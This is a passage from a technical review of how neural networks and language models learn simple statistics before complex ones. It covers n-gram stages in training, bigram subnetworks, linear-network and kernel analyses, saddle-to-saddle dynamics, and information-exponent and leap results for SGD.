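A model might treat artificial text differently from real text. Other researchers have compared models' predictions on ordinary sentences with n-gram tables. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that the predictions of four language models first approached the unigram frequencies and then diverged from them. The divergence is important because improvement at predicting text could explain the first change but not the second. Common words are often the right answer, so any model that gets better at predicting text will come to resemble a frequency table to some extent.

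Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, repeated the comparison on 1,418 checkpoints. Some came from Pythia and from copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The rest came from 18 models they trained on the same text in the same order. Six were transformers, and the others used Mamba or RWKV, architectures that keep a running summary of the text instead of accessing earlier tokens directly. The test words came from natural sentences absent from the training data.

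For each checkpoint, they correlated the model's log probability for each word with the word's n-gram log probability, for n from 1 to 5. In all three architectures, the correlation peaked first for unigrams and then for progressively longer n-grams. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of their own 18 models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures.

They also tried to reconstruct each model's predictions from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. When the influence of frequency peaked, these three explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then fell, most in the largest models, but never dropped below half.

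These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because much of the variance in log-probability comes from some words being thousands of times more common than others. A model can get the frequencies right without being able to predict which of two equally common words fits the sentence.

The similarity measure also complicates the view that models learn about single words first and then pairs. It began to matter within the first 10 to 100 steps, even after the regression accounted for frequency and 5-gram probability. The measure relies on word vectors, which reflect the words that tend to occur near each other, so models may already be using skip-grams, or something like them, when their predictions look mostly like unigram frequencies.

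### Bigrams inside finished models

A model that no longer predicts like a bigram table may still contain one. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models of up to one billion weights for a small set of weights that makes bigram predictions when all the others are set to zero. They left the weights themselves unchanged and trained a mask that determines which ones to keep, by minimising

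cross-entropy(bigram table, masked model) + λ × (share of weights kept)

The first term is small when the masked model's predictions are close to the bigram table's. The second penalises large subnetworks, and λ sets how strongly. The search did not cover the embeddings, which every subnetwork kept.

Every model contained a subnetwork whose predictions had a correlation above 0.95 with those of the bigram table. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the size of the model. In the Pythia model with one billion weights, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

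A search through so many weights might find such a subset even if the model didn't use it. Chang and Bergen also found bigram subnetworks in untrained models, though with lower correlations. Deleting the subnetwork from the trained model gave stronger evidence that the model uses it. This damaged the model's predictions about as much as deleting a slightly larger subnetwork that they had selected to imitate the whole model as closely as possible. The damaged model just repeated a single common token. Deleting a random subset of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

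When a model learns bigrams depends on the measure used. In the one-billion-weight model, the subnetworks matched the bigram table best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to it. The bigram information then became harder to extract. A subnetwork with 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000, but only 0.919 at the end of training (step 143,000). Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses these weights for more refined predictions.

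### Interactions between distant words

N-gram tables cover only neighbouring words. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) instead made imitations of text that limit how many words can interact at once, however far apart they are. A k-body interaction is a term in the formula for a text's probability that depends jointly on k tokens. For example, the parity patterns of three pixels need a three-body term.

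To generate the imitations, they trained simplified transformers to fill in a missing word from the words around it. A single layer adds up a separate contribution from each of the other words, which gives two-body interactions between the missing word and one other word. Squaring the output of one layer before it enters the next multiplies the contributions of two other words, which gives three-body interactions. With n layers, the model can represent interactions of up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 words, which is 3 words for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six.

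They first tested the sequence on artificial data with 20 tokens per example, a vocabulary of 10, and only four-body interactions. The loss of a three-layer model levelled off at the value for the best two-body approximation, then at the value for the best three-body approximation, before reaching the four-body level.

For real text they used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One of the three-body imitations contains the sentence "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball." They trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on the original stories and tested it on the imitations:

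| Largest interaction in the test text | When the loss stopped improving much |
|---|---|
| 3 words | After about 10,000 steps |
| 9 words | After about 30,000 steps |
| 33 words | Still improving at 100,000 steps |

A two-layer model that predicts the next word, as most current language models do, stopped improving on the low-order imitations within 500 steps but kept improving on the others.

The simplest imitation of real text already includes three-body interactions, so the evidence that transformers learn two-body interactions before three-body ones comes only from the artificial data. A sampling program made the imitations by changing real stories word by word over 20 rounds, and Rende and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may leave some correlations behind.

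The number of interacting words isn't the only thing that can determine the sequence. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied a case where this number is always two. In their artificial language, the next token depends on the previous 12, which fall into three groups of four:

p(next token) = softmax(A₁m₁ + A₂m₂ + A₃m₃)

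Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the averages of the one-hot vectors in each group, the matrices A₁, A₂ and A₃ turn them into scores for the next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each earlier token contributes separately to the scores. The groups differ in importance because A₁ is larger than A₂, which is larger than A₃.

The model was a transformer with one layer and three attention heads, which select earlier tokens and pass on information from them. At step 60, all three heads focused mainly on the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head focused on a different group. The most important group was also the nearest in this experiment, but similar stages appeared when Yüksel and colleagues reversed the ordering. When all groups were equally important, the model learned one at random first, then the other two together. With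 only 600 training examples, it gave very little weight to the third group.

So a sequence of stages can come from differences in importance alone. This makes the findings on natural text harder to interpret. Models might learn bigrams before trigrams because they favour low orders, or because each bigram occurs more often. The image experiments left the same question open, but the two explanations are even harder to separate in text, because in any corpus a run of three words can never be more common than either of the pairs it contains.

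Low-order statistics can also slow a model's learning. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) describes transformers that must infer each new sequence's bigram probabilities from the sequence itself. They learned in stages, and much faster on data in which single-token frequencies carried no information. Apparently, a partial solution based on these frequencies can delay the full solution based on bigrams.

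### What the early stages can forecast

Early in training, a language model's predictions approach those of a unigram table and then move away, and they later do the same with a bigram table. In this limited sense, the evidence supports the claim that a language model starts out as an n-gram model, but it doesn't show that the network stores a list of counts or agrees with the table on every word. The stages also overlap. In the regressions of Michaelov and colleagues, the weight on 5-gram probability rose while the weight on frequency was falling, and even late in training the models gave common words too much probability.

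Even so, someone who had only the token counts of the Pile could have forecast roughly what a Pythia model would predict after 100 or 200 steps. But step 256 is less than 0.2% of the way through training, and even step 1,024 is less than 1%.

The early stages are little help in predicting what the finished model will be able to do, partly because all the models go through them. Both the smallest Pythia model and the largest, which has more than 800 times as many weights, pass through a unigram stage. Michaelov and colleagues found that the larger models did better on standard benchmarks only in the last phase, when the three simple quantities explained less of their predictions.

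N-gram tables also run out of data quickly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token sequences, far more than any corpus contains. Current models can work through a long program or proof that nobody has written before, where the relevant tokens may be thousands of positions apart. The exact preceding sequence then has a count of zero, so a table can only fall back on the last few tokens, which rarely determine whether the next step of a proof is correct.

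Biderman and colleagues cite a finding that a smooth overall loss curve can hide sudden gains in particular skills, which become visible only when one splits the loss by type of example. Many of these gains may depend on sparse attention, where the model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that, in small transformers, the time at which this ability emerged followed power laws in properties of the task, the architecture and the optimiser, and that repetition in the data could make it emerge much sooner. Properties of the data other than n-gram frequencies thus help to predict the timing.

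The timing of new abilities may also be partly random. ArXivIQ (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, summarises a study by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues that used pretrained language models and artificial tasks. They found that abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, when the model learned the right attention pattern, and that long contexts and very sparse patterns were the main obstacles. If this holds for large models, even someone who knew the training data completely could predict only a range of likely times for a new ability. The unigram stage, by contrast, comes at nearly the same step in every run of the same model.

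## Why gradient descent reaches simple statistics first

The experiments on images and text show a sequence but don't explain how training produces it. Nobody has derived the sequence for a full-size network, but researchers have derived versions of it for much simpler models, such as a single neuron or a network without non-linearities. The derivations use gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent in which the step size goes to zero and the weights change continuously.

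### One neuron, order by order

Refinetti and colleagues analysed a neuron that sorts inputs into two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Up to a constant, the neuron computes a weighted sum z = w·x, and it outputs σ(z), where σ is an S-shaped function. Training minimises the average of (σ(z) − y)², so the weights follow

dw/dt ∝ E[(y − σ(z)) σ′(z) x]

Next, we expand σ and its slope σ′ in powers of z. Each factor of z contributes one weight and one input value, and the x at the end of the formula contributes one more input value. A term with k weights therefore contains products of k + 1 input values, which are statistics of order k + 1.

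In two coordinates of the data, each class fills a rectangle evenly, and the other coordinates contain only noise. For example, suppose the rectangles are centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), with a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The rectangles are then about 6.9 wide and 3.5 high, so a horizontal line separates them. The ideal weights point along (0, 1), because the second coordinate alone is enough to tell the classes apart.

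At order zero in the weights, only E[yx] remains, which is half the difference between the class means. The weights therefore grow along m = μ₊ − μ₋. In the example, m = (4, 4), which gives both coordinates equal weight.

The first-order term contains the matrix C = E[xxᵀ], averaged over both classes, and the weights come to rest where Cw is proportional to m. It isn't obvious how an average over both classes could help to separate them. But C is the sum of the covariance within each class, S, and a part due to the distance between the means:

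C = S + mmᵀ/4

Multiplying the second part by w always gives a vector along m, so it doesn't affect the direction of the solution. What remains is Sw ∝ m, or

w ∝ S⁻¹m

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard statistical classifier that gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within a class. In the example, it divides the first weight by 4 and the second by 1, which changes the weights from (1, 1) to (1/4, 1), or equivalently (1, 4).

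The second-order term contains third-order moments. Each rectangle is symmetric about its centre, so its third cumulant is zero, and its mean and covariance determine its third moments. Fisher's discriminant is still a solution. If the classes were skewed, the second-order term would also depend on a third-order cumulant.

At third order in the weights, the fourth cumulant K within the classes enters. The weights come to rest where

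c₁m = c₂Sw + c₃K(w, w, w)

Here K(w, w, w) is the vector you get by multiplying K by three copies of w. If the classes were Gaussian, K would be zero and the solution would be Fisher's discriminant, w₁. If they are slightly non-Gaussian, the solution is w₁ plus a small correction proportional to −S⁻¹K(w₁, w₁, w₁). The fourth cumulant of a uniform distribution on an interval is −1.2 times its squared variance, so the correction in the example points along (1, 16), which is closer to the ideal direction than (1, 4) is.

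| Power of the weights | New statistic | Direction in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Difference between class means | (1, 1) |
| 1 | Covariance within each class | (1, 4) |
| 2 | None, because the rectangles are symmetric | (1, 4) |
| 3 | Fourth cumulant within each class | (1, 4) plus a correction along (1, 16) |

The distinction between moments and cumulants matters for the last row. When Refinetti and colleagues replaced the cumulant with the ordinary fourth moment, the correction pointed roughly opposite to Fisher's discriminant.

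In simulations, the neuron's weights first lined up with the difference between the means, then turned towards Fisher's discriminant, and finally approached the ideal direction. Refinetti and colleagues also trained one neuron on Gaussian classes that matched only the means of the rectangles, and another on Gaussian classes that matched both the means and the covariances. Initially, both did as well on the rectangles as a neuron trained on the rectangles. The neuron trained with only matching means then stopped improving at the accuracy of the mean difference, and the other stopped at the accuracy of Fisher's discriminant.

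The derivation assumes that the two classes have the same covariance, the overall mean is zero, and the classes are only slightly non-Gaussian. It treats c₁, c₂ and c₃ as constants, although they depend on the weights. It shows where the weights would settle if the expansion stopped at a given order, but not how long they would take to get there, so the timing comes from the simulations.

The derivation assumes that the classes have equal covariances, which limits what it can explain. Under this assumption, covariances only correct the difference between the means. In the grafting experiments on images, covariances differed between classes, so the networks could also have used them to tell the classes apart. Refinetti and colleagues say the analysis does not readily extend even to two-layer networks. They add that such expansions fail early in training when a network changes its internal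 features, whereas the sequence in their clone experiments continued for much longer.

### Expanding the loss

Belrose and colleagues gave an argument that applies to any network with a smooth loss. They expanded the loss around the average input μ instead of expanding the gradient in the weights. Averaged over the data, the expansion is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (1/2) Σ Lᵢⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/6) Σ Lᵢⱼₖ E[(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ)] + …

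where Lᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼₖ are the second and third derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs, at the point μ. Each term multiplies a central moment of the data by a derivative of the network's loss. The term with single deviations is missing because the average deviation from the mean is zero, so the means enter only through μ.

If the terms up to order k add up to nearly the whole loss, two datasets with the same statistics up to order k must give nearly the same loss. The deletion test relies on this reasoning, which holds for any network. The open question is why the low-order terms should dominate at the start of training.

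Belrose and colleagues scale the inputs to lie between 0 and 1, so that products of more inputs tend to be smaller. They expect this decrease in size to roughly offset the growing number of products if the inputs are independent. The factor 1/k! in front of the order-k term should then make later terms shrink very fast, if the derivatives are well behaved in an untrained network.

But neighbouring pixels are far from independent. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 260 times as many distinct products of three pixels as of two. This count already accounts for the factorial, which mostly cancels repeats of the same product in a different order. So the higher-order terms can be small only if the derivatives are small too, or if the terms largely cancel each other.

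For a single neuron, the loss depends on the input only through z, the weighted sum of its inputs. Each further derivative therefore brings in another weight, and the order-k sum reduces to one derivative times E[(z − z̄)ᵏ]/k!, where z̄ is the average of z. If z follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, this factor is 0.005 at order 2 and 0.0000125 at order 4, which is 400 times smaller. With a standard deviation of 1, it is only 4 times smaller. So the later terms are small mainly because the weights are small, as in the expansion by Refinetti and colleagues.

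Even where the early terms are larger, the argument remains a heuristic. Gradient descent responds to how much the loss changes when the weights change, and a large term can change very little with the weights. Belrose and colleagues say only that the larger terms are "plausibly higher-priority targets". They expect the later terms to grow one after another as the derivatives adapt to the data, but they do not derive this order. The expansion also requires a smooth function. ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero, has a kink, but smooth functions can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

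The size of a term also does not indicate whether it is useful. In the three-pixel parity example, the order-2 term may be the largest at the start, although it carries no information about the class.

### Linear networks learn strong correlations first

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) calculated the exact timing of learning in a network with two layers of weights and no non-linearities, whose output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but two matrices train differently because the gradient for each depends on the weights in the other.

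If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and with equal variance), training depends on the data only through the input-output correlation E[yxᵀ]. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs and has a strength s. In data about animals, for example, one mode might link the difference between birds and fish to the difference between having wings and having fins.

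Let a and b be the strengths with which the two layers represent one mode. They follow

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)
τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

When u is close to zero, so is its rate of growth. The mode therefore stays almost unlearned for a while, then grows quickly, and slows down again as u approaches s. The result is an S-curve:

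u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

Setting u to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

t½ = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

If two modes with strengths 4 and 1 both start at u₀ = 0.001, the stronger one reaches half its final value after (τ/8) ln 3999, or about 1.04τ, and the weaker one after (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.45τ. At 1.04τ, the weaker mode has reached only 0.8% of its final value, so the loss would drop, plateau and then drop again.

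Saxe and colleagues derived the S-curve for modes that begin separately and therefore do not interfere with one another. They then compared it with linear networks that started from small random weights and with a non-linear tanh network. The task had 32 items arranged in a family tree, each with 1,000 features. The formula was a reasonable approximation in both cases, but they warn that the agreement with the non-linear network is "likely to be problem dependent".

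The same kind of analysis can explain the stage in which networks only match how often each answer occurs. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* proves that linear networks with bias terms must pass through this stage. A bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1, so the network can learn the average answer in the same way it learns a correlation.

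However, linear networks cannot explain why second-order statistics are learned before third-order ones. If the labels are +1 and −1, E[yx] is half the difference between the class means, and nothing else about the classes affects training on whitened inputs. Modes can differ in strength, but not in the order of the statistics they depend on. With a single output there is only one mode, so the model predicts no learning sequence for a two-class task.

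### Networks whose weights barely move

One can also simplify a network by keeping its non-linearities but treating its output as a linear function of its weights around their starting values. Simon and colleagues explain that this approximation is accurate when the weights change very little during training. This happens in very wide networks under a common scaling of the initial weights, or when the network's output is multiplied by a large constant. In an experiment they reproduce, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. With an output multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved although the loss fell, whereas with a multiplier of 0.1 they grew and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons.

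When the weights barely move, training depends on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two inputs respond to a small change in the weights:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start of training. Collect the errors on all the training examples in a vector r. With the squared loss, they follow

dr/dt = −ηKr

where K is now the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples. Each eigenvector of this table is a pattern of errors that shrinks without changing shape. If its eigenvalue is λ, the error in that pattern decays as exp(−ηλt), so patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first. In standard networks, these tend to be the slowly varying ones, which is one way to derive spectral bias.

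| Model | Half-learning time, stronger part | Half-learning time, weaker part | Share of the weaker part learned when the stronger is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network, s = 4 and s = 1, u₀ = 0.001 | 1.04τ | 3.45τ | 0.8% |
| Kernel, λ = 4 and λ = 1 | 0.17/η | 0.69/η | 16% |

Both models learn the stronger part first, but the kernel model has no plateau, and its learning of the two parts overlaps much more. In the linear network, strength is s, which measures how strongly an input pattern is related to the correct outputs. In the kernel model, strength is an eigenvalue, which depends only on the inputs, the architecture and the starting weights, so making a pattern more important for the correct outputs increases the error to be removed but doesn't change how fast that error decays.

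How far a real network's weights move determines which description fits it. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to the kernel case. They also note that the kernel approximation excludes feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representation of the inputs, and often overestimates how much data a network needs.

### How much stronger a higher-order signal must be

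The linear network and the kernel learn stronger signals first, whereas the two expansions predict that a network with small weights learns lower-order signals first. In natural images these two orderings often coincide, because low-order statistics tend to be strong as well. But a network could in principle learn a strong third-order signal before a weak second-order one.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, expand the response of each hidden unit in powers of its own weights. If the weights start small, the lowest power dominates, provided that the corresponding statistic of the data isn't zero. For an ordinary neuron σ(u·x), a term with p weights also contains p input values, so the term of power p corresponds to a statistic of order p.

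As a rough guide to how such weights grow, Zhang and colleagues use the equation dv/dt = vᵖ. Adding a factor s for the strength of the signal gives

dv/dt = s vᵖ

The weight grows exponentially when p = 1, but with a higher power it hardly grows while it is small. The time it takes to grow from a small value ε to 1 is ln(1/ε)/s for p = 1, (1/ε − 1)/s for p = 2, and (1/ε² − 1)/(2s) for p = 3.

| Starting weight ε | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
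|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | About 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | About 500,000 |

These times are for s = 1, and doubling the strength halves them. With ε = 0.1, a third-order signal comes first if it is more than 5.5 times as strong as the second-order one. With ε = 0.01 it must be about 50 times as strong, and with ε = 0.001 about 500 times.

The figures come from a toy equation and are not forecasts for a real network. They do suggest that the bias comes from both the data, which determine the strength of each signal, and the network, whose small starting weights impose a penalty that rises with the signal's order. One could test this by training networks on two product features of different order, as in the experiment proposed for images, and varying the size of the starting weights. Larger weights should make it easier for the network to learn the higher-order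 feature first.

Networks in practice often start with weights that are not especially small. But when the data has many dimensions, random weights have only a small overlap with any particular direction, and this overlap can take the place of ε. The information exponent, the lowest order at which the target gives gradient descent a usable signal from a random start, is based on a similar calculation.

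The match between powers of the weights and orders of the data also depends on the architecture. In linear self-attention, a simplified version of the attention in transformers, the lowest-order term contains two weights but products of three input values. The two weights come from the parts that determine which tokens to attend to, and they can't respond to a signal that exists only in the means. A general prediction that networks use order 1, then 2, then 3 would have to account for such differences.

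### From one plateau to the next

The S-curves of linear networks are the simplest example of saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Training slows near a saddle, which produces a plateau, and speeds up again once the weights have moved far enough away.

Zhang and colleagues explain why large networks have many saddles. When a small network has reached the best solution it can express, its gradient is zero. For many architectures, adding a hidden unit with all its weights at zero leaves the network's function unchanged and its gradient still zero. But the new unit could reduce the loss further, so the point is usually a saddle.

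A network can also move between such points while behaving like a smaller one. Two units with exactly the same weights receive the same gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single unit. Near such a state, a wide network behaves for a while as if it had only a few units. Here, a solution is simpler if it needs fewer units, which are neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads, depending on the architecture. A solution that is simple in this sense may still depend on high-order statistics, since even a single unit can respond to them.

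The plateaus can have two causes. In linear networks, the modes differ in strength, so the data determine the order in which the network learns them. If a unit's response is quadratic in its weights, a small lead at the start can be decisive, so the random starting weights determine which unit grows first. For example, under dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.002 reaches 1 at time 499, when one that starts at 0.001 has only reached 0.002.

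Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction in simulations. Making all the modes equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks, but only shortened them in linear self-attention. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, presumably because the largest starting values then lie closer together. Widening the linear networks had little effect. Forecasting the timing in the attention model therefore requires knowing the number of heads and the starting weights as well as the data. This fits the evidence that language models acquire some abilities at partly random times, although linear self-attention is a much simpler system.

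*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) treats the training of two-layer networks with small starting weights as alternating between two steps. While the loss is flat, inactive neurons turn towards the direction in which they would be most useful. Once one becomes active, the active neurons adjust quickly and the loss drops. This approximation predicts the order, timing and size of the drops.

### What carries over to deep networks

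For deep non-linear networks, the firmest results concern only the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with smooth activation functions and a single output. The first r layers start with weights of size ε, and the remaining layers start at an ordinary size. The strength of the signal is

Γ = ‖E[yx]‖

which is the length of the vector of correlations between the inputs and the target. The time the network takes to leave the first plateau grows as follows:

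| Number of small layers | Time to leave the first plateau |
|---|---|
| r = 1 | Proportional to 1/Γ |
| r = 2 | Proportional to ln(1/ε)/Γ |
| r ≥ 3 | Proportional to 1/(Γ ε^(r−2)) |

With two small layers, the delay is logarithmic, as Saxe and colleagues found. With four small layers, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the plateau 100 times as long. The total depth and the width affect only the constant of proportionality. Rawal and DeWeese fitted this constant at one value of ε for each r from 1 to 6, and their formula then closely predicted the times at the other values of ε.

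Γ is a property of the data that one can compute before training, by averaging y times x over the examples. It adds the contributions of all the features in the target as vectors, so two features' contributions can cancel even if each feature has a strong correlation. As the network leaves the first plateau, all the features grow together in fixed proportions rather than one after another. If Γ is zero, as in the parity example, the theory makes no prediction.

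Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, found a related simplicity in how ReLU networks leave the first saddle. In the fastest direction of escape, a single pattern dominates the weights in deeper layers. The largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so in layer 16 it is at least twice as large. Bantzis and colleagues suggest that training then passes through a series of increasingly complex saddles, but they prove results only about the first escape.

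In some networks, the later stages do not appear. Two-layer tanh networks with small starting weights behave like linear networks at first, because tanh is nearly straight around zero. But a tanh network with all its neurons aligned is not equivalent to one with a single neuron, so nothing keeps it close to the solutions of smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect no general series of saddles. Large random starting weights also shorten or remove the plateaus. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that saddle-to-saddle dynamics continue throughout training, especially in deeper networks, "remains an open problem".

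The sequence also depends on the learning rule. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that a simplified version of the optimiser Muon removes the tendency to learn one direction at a time. The linear network shows how this can happen. Muon adjusts each update so that all its directions have about the same size, however strong the signal behind each one is. In an idealised version, a and b then grow at the same constant speed in every mode, so u = t² until it reaches s. A mode of strength 1 is complete at time 1 and a mode of strength 4 at time 2, whereas gradient descent completes the stronger mode first.

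The sequence seen in images also appears with optimisers other than plain gradient descent. Belrose and colleagues trained most of their image networks with AdamW, which rescales the update for each weight separately, and found the same pattern in a network trained with SGD and momentum. But none of the derivations covers AdamW, and the Muon result shows that changing the optimiser can alter the sequence even when the data stay the same.

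## When higher-order structure is slow to learn and when it is not

In the one-neuron model of Ricci and colleagues, SGD needs roughly N³ examples to find a difference that starts at order 4, where N is the number of pixel values in an image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so N³ is about 29 billion. Yet the ResNet18 in the clone experiment began to benefit from higher-order statistics after about 6,400 photographs. The order of a statistic therefore can't be all that determines how long a network takes to learn it.

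### Finding one hidden direction

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, calculated how many examples a single neuron needs in a simple case. The inputs x are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the correct answer depends on them only through one weighted sum:

y = f(z) + noise, with z = v·x

The unknown vector v has length 1. The neuron computes f(w·x) with the correct function f, so training only has to turn w towards v. The overlap m = w·v measures progress. It is about 1/√d for a random initial w, or 0.03 for d = 1,000, and 1 when w = v. Training is one-pass, meaning SGD uses each example only once.

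The next step is to write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on. Each is a power of z minus the parts that lower powers already account for when z is Gaussian, much as a cumulant leaves out what lower-order statistics imply. If uₖ is the coefficient of the k-th polynomial, scaled to have variance 1, the average loss is

L(m) = constant − 2 Σ uₖ² mᵏ

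The information exponent is the lowest k ≥ 1 for which uₖ is not zero. It can be lower than the degree of f. For example, z³ has an information exponent of 1, because the average of z × z³ is 3 and a straight line therefore partly predicts z³. Subtracting 3z removes this correlation, so z³ − 3z has an information exponent of 3.

| Information exponent | Example of f(z) | Examples needed | For d = 1,000 |
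|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² | d log d | About 7,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 1 billion |

These figures leave out constant factors and some logarithms, so they show how the need for data grows rather than exact counts.

The powers of d come from the weak signal at the start. While m is small, the term with the lowest power dominates, and each example increases m by about (δ/d)mᵏ⁻¹, where δ sets the learning rate. For k ≥ 3, m takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps to grow from 1/√d to an appreciable size. A larger δ would reduce the number of steps, but each example also pushes w in a random direction. After n steps, these pushes change m by about δ√n/d, which must stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d. This limits δ to about √(d/n), and substituting this limit into n = d^(k/2)/δ gives n = d^(k−1).

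When k is 2 or more, SGD uses nearly all of the data in this initial search. Once m is no longer small, a number of examples proportional to d is enough for any k. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and m grew little until most of them had been used. When they started the neuron at m = 0.5, 1.5 million examples were enough for z³ − 3z.

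### The order of the target and the order of the inputs

The inputs in this problem are independent Gaussian numbers, so they have no structure. The information exponent describes how the answer depends on the inputs, whereas the distributional simplicity bias (DSB) concerns the statistics of the inputs in each class.

The two are connected because sorting inputs by their answers produces classes with different statistics. In the three-pixel parity example, the eight patterns together have no structure, but each class has a third-order cumulant. In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) work out the connection for a task with two classes, one of which is pure Gaussian noise. The likelihood ratio (how much more probable an input is in one class than in the other) replaces f in the expansion of the loss. If the other class differs from noise only at order 4 and above, finding the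 difference takes about d³ examples, as for a target with an information exponent of 4.

The order of the target can also differ from the order of the statistics in the inputs. If the label of a photograph depends only on its overall brightness, the target has order 1, however intricate the edges in the photograph are. Conversely, z³ − 3z is a target of order 3 even on inputs with no cumulants above order 2. So the higher-order statistics of a dataset don't show which of them a network needs for its task.

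### Staircases and leaps

Most targets contain several terms, and learning one can make another easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1:

h₁ = z₁z₂z₃
h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are three of the d inputs, and the network has to find out which three. A two-layer network can learn h₂ with a number of examples proportional to d, but this is not enough for h₁, which is a bare parity.

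The gradient for a neuron that computes σ(w·x) explains the difference. The term z₁z₂z₃ pushes the weight w₃ in proportion to the average of z₁z₂σ′(w·x), which is roughly proportional to w₁w₂ while the weights are small. With d = 1,000 and random weights of about 0.03, w₁w₂ is about 0.001. For h₂, the term z₁ pushes w₁ strongly from the start. Once w₁ is large, z₁z₂ pushes w₂ strongly, and once w₂ is large too, z₁z₂z₃ pushes w₃ strongly. For h₁, all three weights have to grow together from near zero.

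Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this to a measure called the leap. List the terms of the target in the order that keeps the steps as small as possible, and count how many new inputs each term adds. The leap is the largest of these counts. One-pass SGD then needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d if the leap is 1. All four targets in this table contain the same product of four inputs:

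| Target | Leap | Steps for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | About 1,000 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | About 1,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 3 | About 1 million |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | About 1 billion |

The lower-order terms don't have to form a chain. In z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, the network can identify all four inputs from the single-input terms, so the leap is again 1. Kernel models gain nothing from lower-order terms because their features are fixed, so they need about d³ examples for both h₁ and h₂.

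In a simulation with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons to learn a sum of four products. The products had 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, and each included all the inputs of the one before. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly as the network learned each product. The first took roughly d steps, the next two about d³ each, and the last about d⁴, in line with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5, the number of new inputs in each product.

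They proved the rule only for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with Gaussian inputs and certain families of targets. It remains a conjecture for fully connected networks in general. The conjecture allows for rare exceptions, such as targets with a leap of 1 whose coefficients are so symmetrical that SGD can't learn them in about d steps.

### When pairwise statistics lead to higher-order ones

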